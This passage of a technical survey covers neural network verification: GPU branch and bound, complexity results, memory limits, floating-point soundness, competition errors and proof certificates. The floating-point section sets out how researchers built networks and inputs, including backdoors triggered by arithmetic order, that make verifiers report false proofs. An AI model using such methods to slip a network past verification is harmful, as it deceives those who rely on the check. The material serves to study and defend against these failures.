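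A GPU can process far more subproblems at once than a CPU, provided they all go through the same operations, but it is underused at the start of a search, when only a few subproblems exist. On the small ACAS Xu networks, the CPU-based Marabou and the GPU-based α,β-CROWN performed similarly, with 134 and 138 proofs in the results that Zhou and colleagues collected. On two benchmarks with much larger image classifiers, Marabou proved nothing, while β-CROWN proved 119 and 135 properties. The tools also compute their bounds differently, so the hardware does not explain the whole gap.

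### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a set of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause is satisfied. The reduction turns any 3-SAT formula into a network, so a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

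One way to build the network is to give it an input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. To rule out values in between, the network also computes, for each variable x,

ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

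which is 1 at x = 0 and x = 1 and smaller everywhere else. The output is the sum of all these terms. With n variables and m clauses, it reaches n + m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "the output is always below n + m" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution.

This network has only one hidden layer of ReLUs, so even very shallow networks can be hard to verify. Anyone can check a counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method produces a short proof for every property that holds.

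NP-completeness does not determine how fast the running time must grow. For 3-SAT, the usual assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. The construction above extends this bound to verification, because it uses 2n + m ReLUs and m is only proportional to n in the hardest formulas. If ETH were true, every complete verifier would need time exponential in the number of ReLUs on some networks.

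In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a proof that ETH is false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time of about

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C, times a polynomial factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. A second algorithm, in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), does the same. An internal model at Anthropic, another AI company, found its core without human input.

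The refutation removes the argument for an exponential lower bound on verification, but the bound may still be true. The NP-completeness result stands because it does not rely on ETH, and whether P equals NP is still open. The new algorithm also does not lead directly to a faster verifier. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The usual translation of a neural network has the same problem because it needs Boolean variables for the bits of every multiplication. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights but only 300 ReLUs to split.

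The algorithm has no practical use for 3-SAT either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method practical SAT solvers use.

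### What a faster chip buys

If no subproblem can be discarded early, each further level of splitting doubles the number of subproblems. A chip that is S times faster can then search log2(S) more levels in the same time. A thousandfold speed-up adds about ten levels, so the verifier can fix the signs of ten more neurons. A millionfold speed-up adds about twenty levels, and the 5,000-fold rise in subproblems per second on the base network above adds about twelve.

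Ten levels of input splitting are enough to halve the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs twice, to a quarter of its original width. On the handwritten digit, ten levels would halve the ranges of ten of the 784 pixels once.

Real searches usually grow more slowly, because the verifier proves some subproblems at every level. If it proves 40% of them, the remaining 60% each split in two, and the number grows by a factor of 1.2 per level instead of 2. The same thousandfold speed-up then lets the search go 38 levels deeper. If the verifier consistently proves more than half, the number of unproved subproblems shrinks and the search ends. Tighter bounds lower the growth factor, so they can make a problem solvable when no realistic increase in speed would.

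### Needing fewer subproblems

An ordinary search discards a subproblem once it has proved it and learns nothing from it about the others. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, present BICCOS, which reuses these results. Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on. If s is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, this means

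s1 + s3 ≥ 1

Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut. It holds for the whole problem, so the verifier can add it to every other subproblem. Where neuron 1 is already off, the cut forces neuron 3 on without a split. The cut can also tighten the limit where the verifier has split neither neuron, because bound propagation implicitly allows values of s between 0 and 1 and the cut excludes some of them. BICCOS adds the cuts to bound propagation using multipliers, much as β-CROWN does with split conditions, so this computation can also run on a GPU.

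A cut from deep in the search is weak. If the verifier fixed 20 neurons to prove a subproblem, the cut excludes only one of the 2^20 combinations of those neurons' states. BICCOS therefore tries to drop the neurons that mattered least and checks whether the proof still works. Each neuron dropped doubles the share of combinations the cut excludes. BICCOS also runs many shallow searches before the main one to collect cuts early. Clause learning in SAT solvers similarly records combinations that have failed so that the solver never tries them again.

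Clip-and-Verify makes use of subproblems that the verifier has only partly proved. In the example, CROWN's bound for the whole problem was z ≤ x1 + 2. This is too loose to prove z ≤ 2.5 everywhere, but it does prove it wherever x1 is at most ½. Only inputs with x1 between ½ and 1 remain. On that smaller set, y1 and y2 each lie between −½ and 2, so the upper line for each ReLU becomes 0.8·y + 0.4, and

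z ≤ 0.8·(y1 + y2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

This proves the property with two bound computations and no splits, where ordinary branch and bound needed five.

The method comes in two forms. Relaxed clipping shrinks the range of each input, as in the example, and then updates the hidden intervals from coefficient matrices the verifier already stores. For one network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a new round of bound propagation. Complete clipping recomputes the limits of selected neurons over the exact region that remains, which need not be a box. For a single linear condition, it finds the best multiplier by sorting candidate values, one for each input. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A commercial linear programming solver took about 880 times as long per round, even when Zhou and colleagues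 stopped it after ten iterations.

The table compares the number of subproblems with and without clipping on three benchmarks that use input splitting. The times are totals for all the properties proved.

| Benchmark | No clipping: subproblems | Relaxed clipping: subproblems | Time | Complete clipping: subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 98 s | 5.3 million | 84 s |
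| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 150 s | 1.5 million | 169 s |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 1,166 s | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems for the stable controllers by 96%. Relaxed clipping left more than twelve times as many on that benchmark but took only 17% longer, because each one needed much less work. On the computer systems benchmark, complete clipping took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping, though its search was slightly smaller. Part of complete clipping's extra work is sorting and selecting neurons, which accelerators do less efficiently than matrix products.

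For image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, the gain is in the number of properties proved. Zhou and colleagues ran the four versions below on the same hardware. The last column gives an upper limit on the number of true properties.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
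| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Cuts helped most on OVAL22, where BICCOS closed more than half the gap between β-CROWN and the upper limit. On the larger CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks, clipping helped more. Even with both cuts and clipping, 37 of the CIFAR-100 properties remained undecided.

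A verifier can also save work by skipping some of the bound computations. Ren and colleagues observed that the bound almost always rises or stays the same from one subproblem to the next along a path of splits. Their verifier therefore splits several neurons at once, checks the result, and searches backwards or forwards for the point where the proof first succeeds. On 500 problems from five small image classifiers, this cut the average time by 17% to 30%.

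The hardest searches in *Clip-and-Verify* concern a controller for a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. The verifier had to prove that the controller brings the drone to a stable state from a wide range of starting conditions. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN reached no answer in three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours after 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours after 1.1 billion. For a version with a larger range of starting conditions, only complete clipping finished within three days, taking 29 hours.

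## Memory: fitting a proof onto many accelerators

A verifier can bound thousands of subproblems at once only if they all fit in the GPU's memory. Most of that memory goes to what the verifier computes about the network, and the network itself rarely fills it. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights, according to Ladner and colleagues. At 32 bits each, the weights take up about 0.55 GB, and the larger of the two GPUs available had 24 GB.

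### What a verifier stores

Besides the weights, a verifier stores an interval for every neuron, the coefficient matrices of the current backward pass and, in α-CROWN, the adjustable slopes. The table shows how many numbers these contain for a network with m layers of n neurons, and how much memory they take for seven layers of 1,024 neurons at 32 bits per number. Both are for the case where every neuron is unstable.

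| Data | Numbers stored | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | mn² | 29 MB |
| Intervals | 2mn | 0.06 MB |
| Coefficient matrices for one layer | 2n² | 8.4 MB |
| Slopes, separate for every hidden neuron | m(m − 1)n² | 176 MB |
| Slopes, shared within each layer | m(m − 1)n | 0.17 MB |

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out that CROWN's memory use grows with the product of two layers' sizes. VGG-16 has 150,528 input values and 3.2 million neurons in its first layer, so a dense coefficient matrix linking the two would take 1.9 TB. Müller and colleagues considered an existing GPU version of full CROWN for their comparison, but it ran out of memory on most of their networks.

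The slopes can take up more space than the weights because α-CROWN can use a separate set of slopes to bound each hidden neuron. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* documentation describes a setting that makes all neurons in a layer share one set, which saves memory on very large models but makes the bounds slightly looser.

In branch and bound, each subproblem also needs its own slopes for the backward pass from the output. The network in the table has 6,144 of them per subproblem, or about 25 KB. A batch of 100,000 subproblems needs 2.5 GB for slopes, while the weights they share still take up 29 MB. Subproblems waiting on the list also take up memory, and the zonotope verifier in *Out of the Shadows* (2025) stores only their intervals, which take much less than the full zonotopes.

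### Splitting a network across two GPUs

Companies that train large models spread them over many GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two of the standard methods for doing this to auto_LiRPA and tested them on two Nvidia A40 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each.

Tensor parallelism divides the neurons of a hidden layer between the GPUs. Each GPU stores only the weights into and out of its own neurons and, in the backward pass, only those neurons' coefficients. It multiplies the coefficients by its part of the weight matrix, and the GPUs then add their results together. Because this divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices, two GPUs should each need half as much memory. On a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, peak memory per GPU fell from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. This is slightly more than half because both GPUs need some of the same data, such as the inputs.

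In deeper networks this method loosened the bounds. Computing the hidden neurons' intervals with backward passes would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used IBP for the neurons inside each pair of split layers. With one pair, the bounds matched those from a single GPU to within rounding error, because the affected neurons were all in the first hidden layer. IBP is exact there, since only one linear layer separates those neurons from the input. With two pairs, the bounds were off by 2.5 to 5.6, and with three pairs by as much as 792. These bounds were still valid, but too loose to be useful for proving a margin. A version that ran CROWN across the GPUs could recover most of the lost tightness, but it would need more communication and more complicated code.

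Fully sharded storage divides only the weights. With two GPUs, each stores half of every weight matrix. Just before computing a layer, the GPUs exchange halves so that both have the full matrix, and afterwards they delete the half they received. Each GPU does the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, so the second GPU adds memory but doesn't speed up the computation, and the bounds were identical to the single-GPU bounds to the last bit.

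The table shows the measurements for wide networks. The columns headed "before" give the memory in use before the verifier starts computing bounds.

| Network | Before, one GPU | Before, sharded | Peak, one GPU | Peak, sharded | Peak saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 4,096 | 2.3 GB | 0.4 GB | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB | 34% |
| 4 layers of 8,192 | 8.8 GB | 1.6 GB | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB | 34% |
| 8 layers of 4,096 | 9.7 GB | 0.9 GB | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB | 39% |

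A simple count explains why the peak falls by less than half. If C coefficient matrices are in memory at the same time, one GPU needs room for (m + C)n² numbers. With P GPUs and fully sharded storage, each needs

(m/P + 1 + C)n²

The 1 represents the full weight matrix of the current layer. For four layers, two GPUs and C between 1 and 4, the predicted saving is only 12% to 20%. Adding GPUs shrinks only the first of the three terms.

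The measured savings are larger than that. In the eight-layer network, peak memory fell by 6.5 GB, but the weights take up only about half a gigabyte, so halving them saves about a quarter of a gigabyte. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference to other buffers that auto_LiRPA creates while setting up the network, most of which the sharded version avoids. The saving of 34% to 39% therefore depends heavily on how this library uses memory. For networks 1,024 neurons wide or narrower, the peak saving was negligible.

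A third standard method, pipeline parallelism, gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers. This works well in training, where the GPUs only pass on neuron values at the boundaries between blocks. But a CROWN backward pass runs through all the earlier layers, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin rejected the method because the GPUs would have to send each other full weight matrices at every step. The GPUs could send the coefficient matrix instead, but when a pass bounds a whole hidden layer, that matrix is as large as a weight matrix. The objection is weaker when a pass bounds only a few outputs, because the coefficient matrix is then smaller.

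### Branch and bound fills memory with slopes

Fully sharded storage did not reduce memory use per GPU in a branch-and-bound test. The network had six layers of 256 neurons and about 1.5 MB of weights. With 4,096 subproblems per batch, peak memory was 1,537 MB on one GPU and 1,541 MB on each of two. Almost all of this memory held slopes, which fully sharded storage does not split between GPUs, and exchanging the weights added about 4 MB.

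With 512 subproblems per batch, peak memory on one GPU was 212 MB. Each additional subproblem took about 0.37 MB, so four used as much memory as all the weights. Larger networks showed the same pattern. An image classifier with 95 MB of weights needed more than 4 GB for slopes, and its peak memory rose slightly when the weights were sharded.

An early version of the experiment seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for sharding. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced this to a setting that automatically enlarged the batches on one GPU but not on two, so the two runs did different amounts of work. They then made both runs process the same subproblems.

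Because subproblems don't depend on one another, a more natural way to use several GPUs is to give each a full copy of the weights and its own share of the subproblems, along with their slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin list this as future work, together with dividing the slopes themselves. A verifier with only one GPU can use smaller batches, in which case the search takes longer but can still finish. The developer of Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, used smaller batches for large models and made no other adjustments for individual benchmarks.

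### The coefficient matrix of a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. For a width of 4,096 and a text of 1,000 tokens, a layer holds about 4.1 million values. A dense matrix of coefficients relating each of these values to every input value has 4.1 million rows and as many columns, which takes 67 TB at 32 bits per number.

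If only one token can change, the matrix needs just 4,096 columns and takes up 67 GB. The table shows how these sizes grow with text length.

| Data for one layer | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals only (IBP) | 33 MB | 330 MB |
| Coefficient matrix, one token can change | 67 GB | 670 GB |
| Coefficient matrix, every token can change | 67 TB | 6,700 TB |

AMD's 2026 chip, the Instinct MI455X, has 432 GB of memory and Nvidia's Rubin has 288 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. A rack of 72 chips has 31.1 TB in AMD's design and 20.7 TB in Nvidia's. The 67 GB matrix therefore fits on one chip from either company, while the 67 TB matrix needs three AMD racks or four Nvidia racks. Lower and upper limits each need their own matrix, which doubles the memory needed. GPUPoly doubles it again because it stores every coefficient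 as an interval to guard against rounding errors.

Language models are transformers, whose attention layers mix information between tokens. Saving memory when only one token can change requires a different method, because a backward pass through attention spreads the coefficients over all the tokens. For a text of n tokens, the verifier needs a separate matrix for each of the n² pairs of positions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, avoid this by carrying linear bounds forward through the attention layers. They write each bound as a function of only the tokens that can change, much as a zonotope verifier uses shared variables. Between attention layers, where tokens do not mix, they still use backward passes because these give tighter bounds. When a backward pass reaches an attention layer, it uses the stored forward bounds to go straight to the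 input. The number of matrices for the backward passes then grows with n instead of n².

### Avoiding the dense matrix

The rows of the matrix are independent, so a verifier doesn't have to store them all at once. When a matrix is too large for the GPU's memory, GPUPoly processes the rows in chunks that fit. One row of the 67 TB matrix takes up 16 MB.

This saves memory but takes more time. For a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, an ordinary run on 1,000 tokens takes about 14 trillion operations, and a backward pass for one row from the last layer takes about as many. Processing 4.1 million rows would take 40 hours on a Rubin GPU at its peak 32-bit rate. Computing lower and upper bounds for all 32 layers would take a rack of 72 GPUs about 18 hours. The actual time would be longer because this estimate leaves out the additional values inside each layer, and the resulting bounds could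 still be too loose to prove anything.

Sparsity reduces memory and time, but how sparse the coefficients are depends on the type of network. In a convolutional network with 3 × 3 windows, a neuron depends on a 13 × 13 block six layers back. On a 32 × 32 image, that is about a sixth of the positions, and GPUPoly stores coefficients only for those. Attention has no such limit on distance. In most language models a token depends only on itself and earlier tokens, so nearly half of the matrix is zero, but the rest still takes up about 34 TB.

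Luna (LeCates and Wu) skips stable neurons, which removes rows from the matrix. If only one neuron in ten were unstable, the matrix would shrink tenfold. But most current language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. These are not exactly linear over any interval, so every neuron needs bounding lines.

A low-rank approximation keeps only the most important columns. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this idea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. They tried to prove that an attention head, a component that sets how much each token draws on the others, keeps giving the most weight to the same token when the input changes slightly. For an input of eight tokens, the full matrix has 6,144 columns. They kept the 128 with the largest coefficients and covered the effect of the rest with one extra error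 term per token. If the same share of columns were enough for the example above, 67 TB would shrink to about 1.4 TB, which fits on five Rubin GPUs.

This loosened the bounds. In GPT-2's second layer, the method certified 47.9% of cases, while attacks found no counterexample in 78.1%. The paper attributes this 30-percentage-point gap mainly to the dropped columns. In a much smaller model, where the method kept one column in 16 instead of one in 48, the gap was only 2.5 points. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, the gap grew to 50 points and the time per input rose from 22 seconds to 45 minutes.

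Results beyond the first layer are also not strictly proven, because the paper estimates the size of the error term by sampling and then multiplies it by a safety factor. The paper also gives a strict bound on this term, but on a four-layer test model that bound was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate.

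## Whether an answer from fast hardware counts as a proof

A proof about a neural network normally treats every value as an exact real number, but a chip keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. This rounding can undermine a proof in two ways. First, the verifier also runs on a chip, so a lower bound that it reports as slightly above zero may really be below zero. Second, even a flawless proof applies to the real-number network, and the network in use computes slightly different outputs.

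### A sum that changes sign

Chips usually store numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation in base 2. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24, which is 16,777,216, but not the next one, so adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use sums of this kind to show that a result can depend on the order of the terms. With one more term, the sign changes too. Suppose a network computes a margin as

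2^24 + 1 − 2^24 − ½

The true value is ½, so the network gives the right label. A chip that adds from left to right at 32 bits loses the 1 in the first step and gets −½, which gives the wrong label. A chip that cancels the two large numbers first gets ½.

Programmers often cannot control the order in which a GPU adds numbers. The GPU divides a long sum among many arithmetic units and then combines the partial sums. How it does so depends on the chip and the software, and can vary between runs. In most networks the numbers are far less extreme, and rounding changes an answer only if the margin is already tiny, but an attacker can search for inputs where it is.

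### Wrong answers from verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, carried out such a search. They trained small classifiers for handwritten digits and colour photographs and verified them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier built on a commercial solver that uses 64-bit floating point. The attack had three steps:

1. They took an image for which MIPVerify had proved local robustness and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded. Reducing the brightness by another ten-millionth would have made it fail.
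2. They used the verifier to find the image within the perturbation radius that had the smallest margin. This margin was almost zero.
3. They changed the pixels of that image at random by up to 0.0000002, staying within the radius, and kept the changes that lowered the margin in the software that actually ran the network. They repeated this up to 1,000 times.

If the label changed, the verifier's claim was false for the network as it actually ran. Jia and Rinard tried the attack on 32 images from each data set, with five common ways of computing a convolutional layer. The table shows how many of the 32 attacks succeeded.

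| How the software computed the layer | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, as a matrix product | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, as a matrix product | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, Nvidia library's matrix method | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. It worked best against the Winograd method, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so these counts don't measure how often ordinary proofs fail.

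Looser bounds give some protection. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones, because it could not establish such a small margin. Jia and Rinard therefore built a network to fool CROWN. The label depends on a neuron whose input, in exact arithmetic, comes up to zero but never exceeds it. CROWN proves that this neuron is always off, but rounding errors can push its output above 10^−7, the score of the other label, and the answer changes. The attack worked with all five ways of running the network. Extra layers can multiply the scores by ten million, so that the margin looks normal. Such an attack is a realistic danger when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from someone it does not trust.

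Later verifiers have not solved this problem. Some account for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds on the real-number network are valid. Szász and colleagues proved that such bounds can still be wrong for the network in use, and the sum above shows why. A verifier that cancels the large numbers first computes a margin of exactly ½ without rounding. This is correct for real numbers, but a chip that adds from left to right gets −½. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, for the same reason. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested gave wrong results on networks they built with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only under a certain order or precision of arithmetic.

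### Directed rounding and its cost

A verifier can keep its bounds valid with directed rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. If it adds the example from left to right at 32 bits, the first step gives an interval from 2^24 to 2^24 + 2, the nearest numbers the format can represent. The final interval runs from −½ to 1½, which contains the true value but no longer proves that the margin is positive.

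On a CPU, a program can set the rounding direction for all later operations. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the developers of PyRAT, a verifier in the 2026 competition, describe it as sound for floating point on CPUs. They do not say this about GPUs, which PyRAT uses for larger networks.

A GPU's ordinary arithmetic units also let a program choose the rounding direction for each operation. Its matrix units, which provide most of its speed, offer much less control. On Nvidia's chips, the programmer chooses the number format, but for 16-bit inputs Nvidia does not specify the order in which a matrix unit adds the products or how it rounds the partial sums.

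A verifier that needs directed rounding at 32 bits therefore has to use the ordinary units, which cuts the peak rate on a Rubin GPU to about a third. It also has to store each coefficient as an interval, as GPUPoly does, which doubles the number of multiplications. Together, these changes make the matrix products about six times slower at peak rates. This is only an estimate. Jia and Rinard discuss directed rounding but do not time it. Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap on Embedded Systems*, call the existing remedies far too inefficient for practical use but do not give a figure either.

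α-CROWN could avoid most of this cost. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a true limit, so rounding errors made while choosing them do no harm. The verifier could run its 20 optimisation steps on the matrix units with ordinary rounding, then compute the final bounds once more with directed rounding. If that last pass takes as long as six ordinary ones, the total time rises by about 30% instead of sixfold. The same applies to the β multipliers in branch and bound.

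Directed rounding protects only the verifier's own calculation. To cover a network that may add in any order, the verifier can subtract an allowance for the worst possible error. By a standard result in numerical analysis, if a chip adds n numbers and rounds each result to the nearest value, the error is at most

(n − 1) · u · (the sum of their absolute values)

whatever the order. Here u is half the gap between 1 and the next larger number, which is 2^−24 at 32 bits. For the four-term example, the allowance is about 6, so the verifier correctly returns "unknown". For 1,024 terms whose absolute values add up to 10, it is only about 0.0006. If a chip did the additions in the 16-bit format that TPUs use for multiplication, u would be 2^−8 and the allowance would be about 40, far too large to prove anything. TPUs add the products at 32 bits.

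The allowance for each layer also widens the intervals in all later layers. The formula covers only plain sums, so the Winograd method, which rearranges the calculation, needs its own error analysis. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which ways of running a network a verifier's results cover.

### Exact verification of quantised networks

A verifier could avoid rounding by calculating with exact fractions, but its result would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered this. Small integers are more practical. To make their networks cheaper to run, many companies already quantise them, which means converting the weights and values to integers of, for example, 8 bits.

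*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) describes a quantised layer in three steps. The chip computes the weighted sum in integers, divides it by a power of 2 and rounds down, then limits the result to a fixed range that starts at 0. Integer sums are exact in any order, provided they fit in the available bits. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 2^14 in size, so a sum of 1,024 such products is at most 2^24, and even a 32-bit floating-point unit computes it exactly.

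The verifier still has to account for the rounding in the second step, since a property of the real-number network can fail after quantisation. An 8-bit neuron's output is a step function with up to 256 levels instead of two straight lines, which makes methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient. Exact tools instead translate the network into a logical formula about individual bits and pass it to a solver. These tools could once handle only much smaller networks than verifiers for real-number networks could. Henzinger and colleagues made the exact approach up to three orders of magnitude faster, partly by computing some values in advance and using as few bits as possible for each variable.

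They also proved that the exact problem is PSPACE-hard. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as verifying real-number ReLU networks. The proof uses numbers whose length in bits can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so it does not apply to a fixed width such as 8 bits. At a fixed width, anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, so the search for one remains in NP.

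An incomplete verifier can avoid the translation into bits by treating each rounding step as an unknown error of less than one unit and adding that error to its intervals. This loosens the bounds, but the proof holds for the quantised network on any chip that does the integer arithmetic correctly. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known bound, as a promising route to proofs that hold in practice.

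### Faults in the verifiers

An ordinary programming error can also make a verifier report a false proof. The annual competition detects some of these false proofs by comparing the tools' results. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it.

In earlier years, the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so a correct proof and an accepted counterexample could exist for the same problem. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, which requires the input to lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers then run the input on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct, and any tool that claimed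 a proof receives the penalty for a wrong answer. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the arithmetic in this reference run is also rounded, so a counterexample very close to the boundary might fail on another machine.

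Eight of the thirteen tools gave incorrect results in the main part of the competition:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classification (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classification (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classification (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks built from 3-SAT formulas (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Shifted images of digits (7) |
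| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation (2) |
| CORA | 1 | Networks built from 3-SAT formulas (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

These figures include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out.

The competition can also miss false proofs, because it usually detects them only when another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox tests selected inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound. The competition still accepted 204 of them as correct. ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of a set of small vision transformers, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's creators had removed the properties for which they could find a counterexample, so the other tools had little chance of exposing an error.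 ACT may be right, but in 2023 Marabou also reported a proof for every property in this benchmark, and Zhou and colleagues note that Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound.

In SoundnessBench, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues planted the counterexamples themselves, so they can recognise a false proof even if no tool finds the counterexample. They also included properties without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

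The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from how their shared library handled a layer that averages small windows of an image. The library assumed that the distance from one window to the next always equals the width of a window. On one network where the two differed, α,β-CROWN gave false proofs for all nine of the properties with hidden counterexamples when it split neurons, and for six of the nine when it split inputs. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 90% to 100% of such properties on vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an outside solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

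The competition has since adopted versions of the benchmark. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), all the properties were false, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version had 60 properties, and five tools each proved 14 of them. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers, and α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, gave one.

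### Proof certificates

A proof certificate lets anyone check a "proved" answer without trusting the verifier, much as they can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Each certificate is a tree that follows the verifier's splits, with a short proof at the end of each branch.

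The two-input example shows how this works. To prove that z never exceeds 2.5, the verifier split on the signs of y1 and y2 and ended with three cases. In one of them, both are non-negative. The certificate contains a list of multipliers for this case, and the checker uses them as follows:

1. It writes down the equations that hold in this case. If r1 and r2 are the outputs of the two ReLUs, these are z = r1 + r2, r1 = y1, r2 = y2, y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2.
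2. It multiplies each equation by its multiplier, which here is always 1, and adds the results. Everything cancels except z = 2·x1.
3. It inserts the limits on the inputs. Since x1 is at most 1, z is at most 2. A counterexample would need z above 2.5, so this case contains none.

The checker does the same for the other two cases and confirms that each split covers both signs of the neuron. If the verifier tightened an interval along the way, the certificate must also include a justification for that step. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear conditions of a case contradict each other. Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but the checker only has to multiply and add to verify them.

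On the ACAS Xu networks, producing certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average and succeeded in almost all cases. Checking a certificate was usually considerably faster than solving the original problem.

The main difficulty with proof certificates is their size. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove facts that the verifier derived during its search but that are unnecessary for the proof. Their best method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verification time.

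A GPU verifier such as β-CROWN could produce certificates in a similar way by recording the slopes and multipliers for each final subproblem. A checker would then need only one careful bound computation per subproblem, with no optimisation. For the network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the slopes take about 25 KB per subproblem, so a search that ends with a million subproblems would produce a certificate of about 25 GB. The NeuralSAT team, which also uses GPUs, has published a method for generating and checking proofs (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025). Ladner and colleagues name certificates for all "proved" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

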